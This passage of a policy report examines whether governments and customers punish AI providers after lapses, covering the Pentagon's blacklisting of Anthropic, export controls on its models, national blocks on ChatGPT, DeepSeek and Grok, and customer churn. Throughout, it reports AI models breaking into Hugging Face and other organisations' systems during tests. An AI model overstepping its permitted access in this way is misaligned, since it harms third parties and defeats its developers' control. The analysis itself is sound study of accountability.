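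Intent can't fully explain the apparent lack of sanctions, because the government can act against a company without proving a crime. It restricted exports to NSO without a conviction, and it can suspend a contractor while it investigates. It has similar tools for American AI providers, as the June 2026 export order and the blacklisting of Anthropic show. It apparently used none of them against OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and in August the Defense Department added ChatGPT to its internal portal.

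The department may have planned this before July, or decided that a test with the filters off had no bearing on the product its staff would use. Dependence seems a weaker explanation, since the department was only then adding ChatGPT to the portal, which already offered Gemini. It could have waited for the results of an investigation with little disruption. Officials may have wanted a useful product enough to overlook the break-in without depending on it.

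The government was already in dispute with Anthropic, so officials who wanted a reason to prosecute the company had one from 30 July. The absence of charges suggests that the legal obstacles and the limited harm were real, and not just excuses for protecting a favoured provider. But federal agencies were still using Claude, so the government's dependence on it could still be part of the explanation.

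A foreign company does not always provoke a crisis either. OpenAI and Anthropic are both foreign to the European Union, and EU officials responded with questions. But the United States is an ally of most EU members and supplies much of their AI, and either fact could have made the officials more patient than they would have been with a Chinese provider.

### The lettuce that a food producer withdrew

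Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, compared OpenAI to Taylor Farms, a Californian food producer. Investigators had linked the producer's lettuce to an outbreak of a parasitic illness but had not confirmed it as the source. Taylor Farms said it would remove the lettuce from sale indefinitely while the FDA investigated. OpenAI, by contrast, had admitted that its models were responsible. Calvin said the company was also saying that it did not know how to prevent a repeat, which he called "pretty nuts".

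The comparison helps to separate precaution from punishment. Taylor Farms' lettuce came off the shelves without anyone having to prove that it had made people ill, let alone that the company had intended it to. Likewise, the difficulty of proving intent does not justify OpenAI continuing a dangerous test.

The lettuce comparison works less well as an argument for withdrawing ChatGPT. The lettuce in shops was the suspected source of the illness, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the filters used in the public versions. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype, which was never on sale. Stopping the hacking tests until OpenAI could contain them, as the attorneys general demanded, would have been the equivalent of removing the lettuce. OpenAI tightened its controls in July and paused some training in September, but did not publicly agree to that demand.

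The harm also fell on different people. Contaminated food makes its buyers ill, so they have good reason to stop eating it, and shoppers could buy another company's lettuce or another vegetable the same day. ChatGPT's users lost nothing when a model attacked Hugging Face, but would have lost a tool they valued if OpenAI had withdrawn it. Dependence could therefore help explain why ChatGPT stayed available and the lettuce disappeared, but so could the difference in who was at risk.

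## Governments that blocked or blacklisted an AI provider

By the time OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the US government had already cut off an AI provider, Anthropic, twice that year. The Defense Department blacklisted the company in early March for refusing the department's contract terms, and in June the Commerce Department restricted its two most advanced models over a reported weakness in their safeguards. Only the second action concerned safety, but both took a leading AI model away from people who were using it. Those affected by the blacklisting included American officers fighting a war.

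### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

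That autumn, the department asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible.

Pentagon officials then realised how much they relied on Anthropic. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether they had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic described the question as routine, but *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared the software might refuse to work in the next operation. Until shortly before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Claude was the only AI model it had authorised for classified systems.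 Michael said the Pentagon's leaders saw that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Dependence therefore helped to cause this sanction. A restriction in one contract does little harm to a customer with several suppliers, who can use another product for the forbidden task, but it is alarming to a customer with only one. Emerson expected the weaker side of such a relationship to look for alternatives, and Michael did so. He approached OpenAI, and the department also brought in Grok's maker, xAI, because he wanted "redundancy".

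On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department might designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the department could declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the government needs it. The second threat also shows that a government, unlike most customers, can try to force a supplier to keep supplying.

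Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Many contractors acted before they knew exactly what the law required. Ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. These customers were reacting to the government's displeasure, so their departures don't show how they would respond to a safety lapse.

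### Seven months to stop using Claude

Trump wrote that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology. In the same post, he gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to stop using it. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that the department would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

Civilian agencies cut off Claude much faster than the military did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's post, Veterans Affairs suspended access four days later, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The military and the civilian agencies were responding to the same order against the same company, so dependence on Claude is a good explanation for why the military took longer. Another possible explanation is that civilian officials hurried to show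 loyalty, whether or not their staff could do without Claude. The health department was already disabling the model when it told employees to work out what depended on it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, a day after Trump's post. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the military used Claude in the war, which the ban's phase-out allowed. Nearly three weeks later, the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing its Anthropic products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explains that technicians have to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can handle classified information.

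The department had set itself a 180-day limit, which ran out around the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, including all the work on Maven. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

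A phase-out can make sense where an immediate ban does not. In the earlier example with a six-month wait for a substitute, an immediate ban left the public 26 worse off. Suppose the regulator instead orders the ban now but lets people use the product until the substitute arrives. Users then lose only the difference between the two products, 2 a month for 18 months, or 36. If the ban's benefits of 70 build up evenly over the two years, the delay reduces them to 52.5. The net gain is 16.5, more than the 5 from a fine. A government that depends on a product can therefore still ban it, if it can tolerate the risk until a substitute arrives.

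The Defense Department claimed the risk was too urgent to give Anthropic notice before the designation, yet it kept using Claude in a war. Either the danger was less urgent than officials said, or they thought losing the model at that moment would be even worse.

The department also replaced Claude with products that some staff may like less. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he had led the campaign against Anthropic and had a strong reason to say so. Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from the government's setup, which didn't let the official build agents or connect AI to email, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was the better model.

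### An exception for Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department. One of Axios' two sources said others in the department were using the model too. Axios couldn't establish what the NSA was doing with it, but most organisations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses.

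This is stronger evidence of dependence than the phase-out, because the NSA was apparently starting to use a new Anthropic product rather than slowly giving up an old one, while the NSA's parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. However, the sources were anonymous, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would comment.

Other parts of the government also wanted Mythos. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). Civilian agencies had to protect power grids and banks from hackers, and Anthropic's two restrictions didn't affect that work. These agencies could legally deal with the company because a California judge had suspended the orders against it on 26 March. The Defense Department could still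 exclude Anthropic under a separate law.

The same article quotes a defence official who said at the height of the dispute that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good". Usefulness could keep officials negotiating, but they still carried out the threat.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. The first, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive military system. Michael argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed that once it has delivered a model to the military, it cannot alter it, shut it down or see how people use it. The government then retreated from its claim about secret access and argued mainly that it could no longer trust the company.

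On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The department had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract, saying they were "very close". Lin thought officials who feared sabotage would not have done this. The department can still choose another supplier by lawful means under her ruling. MeriTalk reports that the ruling also covers orders at eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

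The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its use. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one that such manipulation requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic may be unable to reach a deployed model, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the department will need new versions. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

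The judges did not object to Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they disagreed with her about why officials acted. They thought the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation. Lin pointed out that Michael had complained in his memorandum about the company's statements to the press. On either view, no safety lapse led to the designation.

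In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant the 2018 law for deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar complaint about the pressure on suppliers in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If Henderson is right, the designation gave the government more power over the companies it had just begun to depend on.

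On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court decides, one designation is void and the other remains in force (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

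### Eighteen days of export controls

The second action began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by the company. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a small group of users. Anthropic said the weakness in the safeguards was narrow and the government had not explained its position in detail. It switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort customers by nationality.

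The order mainly disrupted businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an advisory note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they had to find every tool that sent requests to the model, disable or redirect it, and check whether their contracts and data rules permitted a different model. A company whose software automatically adopted Anthropic's latest model could have been using Fable 5 without realising it.

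There appears to be no public estimate of the total cost, but a short shutdown is expensive mainly for customers who have no backup or whose systems are hard to change. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. If Fable 5 was worth $1 million a year to an insurer and Opus 4.8 was worth $950,000, using the weaker model for 19 days would cost the insurer only about $2,600. If redirecting and retesting its software cost $20,000, switching would account for most of the loss. Without any substitute, the insurer would have lost about $52,000 over the same period.

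In the last week of June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
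- to report malicious activity to the government

The Commerce Department can reimpose the order if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. As reported, none of the three promises sets a standard that the safeguards have to meet. The promise about future models may be the most valuable to the government, because it gives officials influence over products Anthropic has not yet built.

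The cybersecurity firms may have regained access first because they depended on Mythos 5, since companies that defend others against hackers probably had the most use for it. But they were also few and easy to vet, so letting them back carried little risk. The only public explanation for the full reversal is Anthropic's commitments.

Even so, the order counts against the claim that useful providers escape punishment. It is the closest example of the US cutting off an AI provider over a safety problem, and officials imposed it on a company whose models their own agencies wanted. They responded more harshly to a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards than to OpenAI's actual break-in a month later. Part of the reason may be legal. Export controls are an obvious way to keep foreigners from using a product sold worldwide, but they do little about an internal test that goes wrong. OpenAI had also limited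 the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June when the government asked, so officials had less need to order it to act.

### Allies who lost access

Foreign users had done nothing to provoke the order, and their governments had no say in it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Some European lawmakers called the American power to switch off a model a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to develop its own technology. The EU had already launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers earlier that month, and the order strengthened the case for it.

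Allied governments had poor options for retaliating, and none is known to have done so. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Axios that open Chinese models could be an attractive backup for some purposes. But he thought no country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make the administration reconsider. Dependence seems to have made these governments more careful about the American government than about Anthropic.

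Three years earlier, Italy had also blocked an AI model that customers were already using, although the research firm Gartner called the later block the first of its kind by a government.

### Blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT was four months old, and although many people enjoyed it, few organisations relied on it for their work. Programmers soon found ways round the ban. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini criticised the decision, but the authority was independent of him.

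OpenAI restored the service in Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. It had published clearer information about how it used data, given people a way to object to training on their data, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI could make these concessions without changing the model.

In January 2025 the same authority indefinitely blocked DeepSeek's chatbot after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The following month, South Korea suspended new downloads of the app but let existing users continue using it. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and allowed Korean users to keep their prompts out of its training data.

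Australia and Taiwan also barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Officials worried that a Chinese company would have access to government data, a concern that a better privacy policy would not have resolved. The bans caused little disruption because government staff had hardly begun to use the chatbot and had American alternatives. Anyone could still download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own computer.

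The blocks on Grok came closest to sanctions for a safety lapse. In early January 2026 people were using it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. The Philippines restored access after about a week, Malaysia after 12 days and Indonesia after three weeks, in each case after Grok's operators promised new safeguards. Indonesia said it would block the service again if the violations returned.

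On 12 January, two days after Indonesia acted, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on Pentagon networks. The department had not yet built anything important on Grok and could have waited for the scandal to pass, so dependence doesn't explain why it went ahead. Hegseth wanted models without limits on lawful military use, and xAI was willing to provide one. Officials may also have considered fake images on a social network irrelevant to military work.

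### Delays, exceptions and politics

| Action | Alternatives for those losing access | Reason | Duration | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence designation of Anthropic, 2026 | At first, no other model cleared for classified work | Refusal of contract terms | One of two designations still in force after nine months | None announced |
| US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Older Claude models and competitors' models | Reported weakness in safeguards | 18 days | Three commitments on security and cooperation |
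| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | Few similar chatbots, but little work relied on ChatGPT | Privacy and age checks | About four weeks | Clearer information, a right to object and age checks |
| Italy's block on DeepSeek, 2025 | Several other chatbots | Privacy | No fixed end | None agreed when the block began |
| South Korea's limit on DeepSeek, 2025 | Several other chatbots | Privacy | About ten weeks | New privacy policy and a choice about training |
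| Blocks on Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026 | Several other chatbots | Sexualised images | One to three weeks | Promised safeguards |

The provider's response explains the length of these cut-offs better than dependence does. The Grok blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were among the shortest, even though almost nobody there needed Grok in particular. OpenAI, xAI and, in June, Anthropic offered concessions and got their access back within weeks. DeepSeek returned to South Korea after changing its policy, but stayed blocked in Italy, which it said had no authority over it. Anthropic wouldn't give up its two restrictions and stayed on the Pentagon's blacklist. ZTE also made large concessions before it returned to American suppliers in 2018, though that took a president's intervention as well.

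Whether a provider concedes depends partly on what it would have to give up and on the size of the market at stake. Anthropic could promise to report malicious activity without abandoning any principle, but the Pentagon wanted it to drop restrictions that Anthropic considered essential to its purpose. The export order kept Anthropic from selling its best models to anyone, which a company can't sustain for long.

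Dependence had a clearer effect on how governments carried out the cut-offs. The Defense Department took seven months to remove Claude, while civilian agencies did it in days, and the NSA reportedly used Mythos in the meantime. For a while, these exceptions made the sanction much weaker than Hegseth's announcement suggested. But the department used that time to bring in other suppliers and then completed the removal. Michael now regards reliance on a single model as a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. People also got around Italy's block on ChatGPT, but they could do so whether or not they needed the product.

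The American government's choice of which AI companies to punish probably had more to do with politics than with how much it depended on them. In February the military needed Anthropic more than it needed xAI, yet it blacklisted Anthropic and welcomed xAI in the middle of a scandal. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Axios reported that some officials enjoyed imposing the designation. But xAI also accepted the condition that Anthropic refused, so the effects of politics and contract terms are hard to separate. No company friendly to the administration has insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, which would be a better test.

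Law and custom also affect whether a government blocks a provider. Britain needed Grok as little as Malaysia did, but its communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation and left the service running. Some governments may have considered blocking a model they relied on and decided against it. Those decisions would be the best evidence that dependence prevents cut-offs, but they are the least likely to become public.

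## Whether customers leave

Customers can punish a provider by no longer paying, and they don't need a statute or proof of intent to do it. After a scandal, many say they will leave, and user numbers and sales figures later show how many did.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. People urged one another to delete their accounts. But Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users in the following quarter, 11% more than a year earlier, according to The Drum's *Facebook reels from slowest-ever growth as privacy woes gnaw at long-term profits* (2018).

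But Facebook had stopped growing in its richest markets. In North America it stayed at 185 million daily users. In Europe it lost 3 million of its 282 million, the first fall in figures that go back to 2009, MM+M reported. Facebook blamed the European Union's new data protection law, which took effect that May. North America had no such law, so the lack of growth there may be better evidence that users were reacting to the scandal, though Facebook may simply have run out of people to sign up.

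Most of the Europeans who stopped visiting Facebook daily probably didn't leave altogether. Monthly users in Europe fell by only 1 million, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook reports lower than expected growth after a quarter of data scandals*. The figures also exclude Instagram and WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, so anyone who moved to those was still using the company's products.

People who leave Facebook lose contact with friends who stay, and a rival can't solve that by building a better site. ChatGPT's users have less to lose, because a chatbot works just as well if none of their friends use it.

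### CrowdStrike's customers and their discounts

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The failure hurt CrowdStrike's own customers, who could have bought similar software from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks or SentinelOne.

Almost all customers stayed. The company's gross retention, which measures how much subscription revenue comes from customers who don't leave, was over 97% in the first full quarter after the outage, down less than half a percentage point, according to AlphaStreet's record of the earnings call. Many customers had contracts that were not yet due for renewal, so that quarter alone is weak evidence. But customers' concern also seems to have eased. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a survey in which 24% were still considering a replacement,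 down from 44% in the month of the outage.

To keep customers, CrowdStrike offered "customer commitment packages" that included discounts and extra software. The cost of these packages shows up in net retention, which compares what the same customers pay from one year to the next, including any upgrades and price cuts. It doesn't show up in gross retention, because a customer who stays at half price still counts as fully retained. CrowdStrike's net retention fell from 119% to 112% in the year to January 2025, according to Latka.

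CrowdStrike reported that its recurring revenue grew by 23% that year to $4.24 billion, so it must have started the year at about $3.45 billion. Seven percentage points of that is about $240 million, while a half-point fall in gross retention would be worth only about $17 million. Customers who stayed but bought less, or paid less, may therefore have cost the company over ten times as much as customers who left. Growth might have slowed somewhat without the outage, but counting only the customers who left would miss most of the penalty.

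A provider can also keep a customer with a smaller discount if the customer depends on it more. In the earlier example, staying with a disgraced AI provider costs an insurer $200,000 and leaving costs it $150,000, so the provider has to offer a discount of more than $50,000 to keep the insurer. If leaving cost $190,000 instead, a discount of just over $10,000 would be enough.

The packages compensated customers for one failure, but they may also have made CrowdStrike harder to leave after another. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company said the packages were leading customers to sign longer contracts and adopt more of its products. Customers who accept such terms give up some bargaining power if the company fails again.

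### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The largest known consumer revolt against an AI provider began on the last weekend of February 2026. The US government had just cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions on military use, and hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Instagram account of a campaign called QuitGPT quickly gained about 10,000 followers.

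The figures below are estimates by two firms that track app use, Sensor Tower and Apptopia. They come from Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | US uninstalls 295% higher than the day before | US downloads 51% higher than the day before |
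| 2 March | More than 5,000 one-star reviews | More US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time |
| 9–15 March | US uninstalls peaked at about 200% above average | – |
| March | 38.7% of daily users among seven leading apps | 10%, up from about 4% in February |
| May | 46.4% of all users, on apps and the web | 10.3% |

The March and May rows use different measures, so they don't mean that ChatGPT recovered. By June, uninstalls had fallen back towards the average.

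The most dramatic figures exaggerate the loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on 28 February, but that was a Saturday, when people probably use it less. By Sunday the number was only 2% lower than a week before, according to Lee. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of its users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Some of Claude's new users may never have used ChatGPT and may have heard of Claude only because of the dispute.

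ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's US download chart within about two weeks, roughly when uninstalls peaked. 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived because of the ranking, but the chart ranks apps by new downloads, so an app can be first while unusually many people are deleting it. ChatGPT's downloads were 8% higher in March than in February.

By June, the organisers said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Some of them may not have done so, and ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, over 1,500 for every pledge. It had grown by 62% in a year, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

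Claude's gains outlasted the anger at ChatGPT, but they had begun before the dispute. The New Consumer (2026) dates the upturn in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025, and ChatGPT's share of daily users had already fallen for three straight months by the start of March. The dispute seems to have sped up the shift. Claude's share rose from under 2% in December to about 4% in February, then reached 10% in a single month.

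OpenAI's Pentagon deal was a political choice rather than a safety lapse. Some users feared that the government would use ChatGPT for surveillance, but the campaign against OpenAI also attacked its president's large donations to a group supporting President Trump. The campaign shows that consumers can react to a provider's conduct within hours, but not that they would do so after a break-in.

### Subscribers with little loyalty

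Consumers often leave AI providers even without a scandal. Mark Egan and three colleagues studied anonymised American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They found that providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. By comparison, companies that sell software to businesses typically keep 91% of their revenue from existing customers. Egan and his colleagues concluded that consumers see the leading chatbots as close substitutes and are much more loyal to AI than to any one provider.

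Other records suggest more loyalty. CBS News reports that the bank PNC found AI subscriptions lasted seven months on average. YipitData's *10.2% of Canva Subscribers Also Paid for ChatGPT* uses a panel of Americans who share their electronic receipts. Among those who paid for ChatGPT in December 2025 and didn't also pay for Claude, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. At that rate, about 65% would remain after a year, so the two studies must cover different subscribers or kinds of payment.

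Of the ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude, only 72.5% still subscribed to ChatGPT after six months. They were about 40% more likely to leave, in a period that included the QuitGPT campaign. This would fit the idea that having a substitute makes it easier to punish a provider. But people who pay for two chatbots are probably more demanding and might have dropped the weaker one anyway.

Such frequent departures make a sanction hard to detect. A provider with 10 million subscribers that keeps 45% of them for a year loses about 106,000 a week. If 700,000 people cancelled in protest, the loss would equal less than seven weeks of ordinary departures. Researchers would notice if all 700,000 left at once, but probably not if the cancellations were spread over a year.

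The card study ends in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nordqvist (2026) also points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card records can't show why anyone left. But switching did rise around major model releases, which suggests that many consumers follow performance.

Most consumers could also do without any chatbot for a while. *What is Generative AI Worth?* used choice experiments to estimate how much money American adults would want to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40 and the mean was $124.50, so a minority evidently values them highly. People should want much less to give up one provider while keeping the others. Dependence is therefore a weak explanation for most consumers who stay with a provider after a lapse. They may disapprove and carry on, as participants did in the experiments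 on moral decoupling, or they may never have heard of the lapse.

Customers may become more loyal as providers connect chatbots to people's other accounts. In early 2026 Google began linking Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and its search engine, which a rival would find hard to copy. But Anthropic has made switching easier by letting new users import the memory another chatbot has built up about them. Customers' current lack of loyalty casts doubt on how much platform power AI providers have, since people who would drop a chatbot for a slightly better one may not bother to defend it against a regulator.

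### Businesses after the summer break-ins

Changing models takes a business much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of the companies had replaced the model in a working system and kept the rest. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the replacement almost as simple as changing a setting.

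About a third of all the companies surveyed had accepted weeks of work to change a model. If they will do that for a better or cheaper one, switching costs alone can't explain why they stay with a provider after a lapse, and they must also think the lapse matters less than the improvement did. But many probably moved to a newer model from the same provider, which would fit the earlier finding that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year. Changing provider can require new contracts and security checks as well as engineering.

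OpenAI was still the leading supplier of agent software in August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports that 53 of 162 companies named OpenAI's platform as their main one, while 39 named Google's and 18 named Anthropic's. This count covers a small group in a single month, so it can't show whether OpenAI had gained or lost customers since the attack. A business angered by the attack might also have needed until the autumn to leave.

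In the survey, 69% of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Yet slightly more of the American businesses on Ramp's payment platform paid Anthropic than OpenAI in October. Many businesses therefore pay for Claude without depending mainly on Anthropic's platform to run their agents. After similar lapses, Anthropic would probably lose business customers faster than OpenAI, even if both companies' customers were equally upset.

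Businesses also had reasons to stay besides dependence. The break-ins harmed other organisations, and OpenAI's happened in a test with the filters off. Hugging Face, the victim, chose not to sue, which may have reassured some customers. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July then made it harder to find a supplier with a better record.

Customers who stayed may have demanded better terms, such as prompt notice of incidents. CrowdStrike's experience suggests that these demands could cost a provider more than losing customers does. But contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders would learn of the new terms only from lower revenue, if at all.

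Insurers can make AI more expensive to use by refusing to cover the damage it causes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. The wording came out before the summer's break-ins and applies to every provider, so it isn't a response to any provider's lapse. A business without cover would pay for any damage itself, which gives it a reason to choose a careful provider. But insurers would put far more pressure on a careless provider if they excluded only its models or charged its customers more.

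Some businesses could stop buying from the large providers by running an open-weight model. Hugging Face turned to one during the attack, and the startup Lindy reportedly switched to save money. The export order in June gave businesses another motive, since no government can switch off a model that a business has already copied. None of these reasons for switching involves punishing a provider for a safety lapse. An open-weight model isn't necessarily safer, and its developer can't shut it down if an agent running on it starts breaking into computers.

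### OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's shares

OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn, at least for a while. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Fortune reported this in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* in December 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

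The timing makes it plausible that customers were reacting to the break-ins, especially after the reports of many more incidents in September. But rivals were also releasing new models, which is when consumers tend to switch. OpenAI had paused some of its own training, and businesses may have been cutting costs. The break-ins also can't easily explain why customers would prefer Anthropic, whose models had entered other organisations' systems too.

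Even the size of the change is easy to get wrong. The $70 billion figure that news organisations widely reported in September included the full value of sales through partners, as Axios explained in October. Comparing it directly with November's $50 billion would wrongly suggest a collapse.

The direct cost of the attack was small. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of computing time, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Even $15 million is less than three hours of revenue at November's rate, and OpenAI may have taken the computing time from its existing research budget. Forlini thought a lower price for OpenAI's planned share sale was a bigger risk.

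Anthropic sold its shares first, on 19 November 2026. It raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and the shares closed their first day up 17%, the Associated Press reported. They fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

The break-ins and the federal inquiry into Anthropic's safety incidents didn't stop investors from buying. But a share price reflects everything investors expect of a company, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth without the incidents. The incidents may have cut its value by billions and still left it very high. The price swung so much in the first two weeks that a modest discount for poor safety would be impossible to see.

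A high price doesn't prove approval either. Investors who thought the break-ins were disgraceful would still have had a reason to buy if they expected other people to be lenient, with no large fine and few lost customers.

### What customers punish, and where their money goes

There is stronger evidence that customers punish poor performance than that they punish safety lapses. Consumers switch when a better model appears, and businesses spend weeks replacing one model with another. CrowdStrike's customers mostly stayed after a very bad failure, but they bought less or paid less than they otherwise might have. There is no clear sign that many customers left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the July break-ins.

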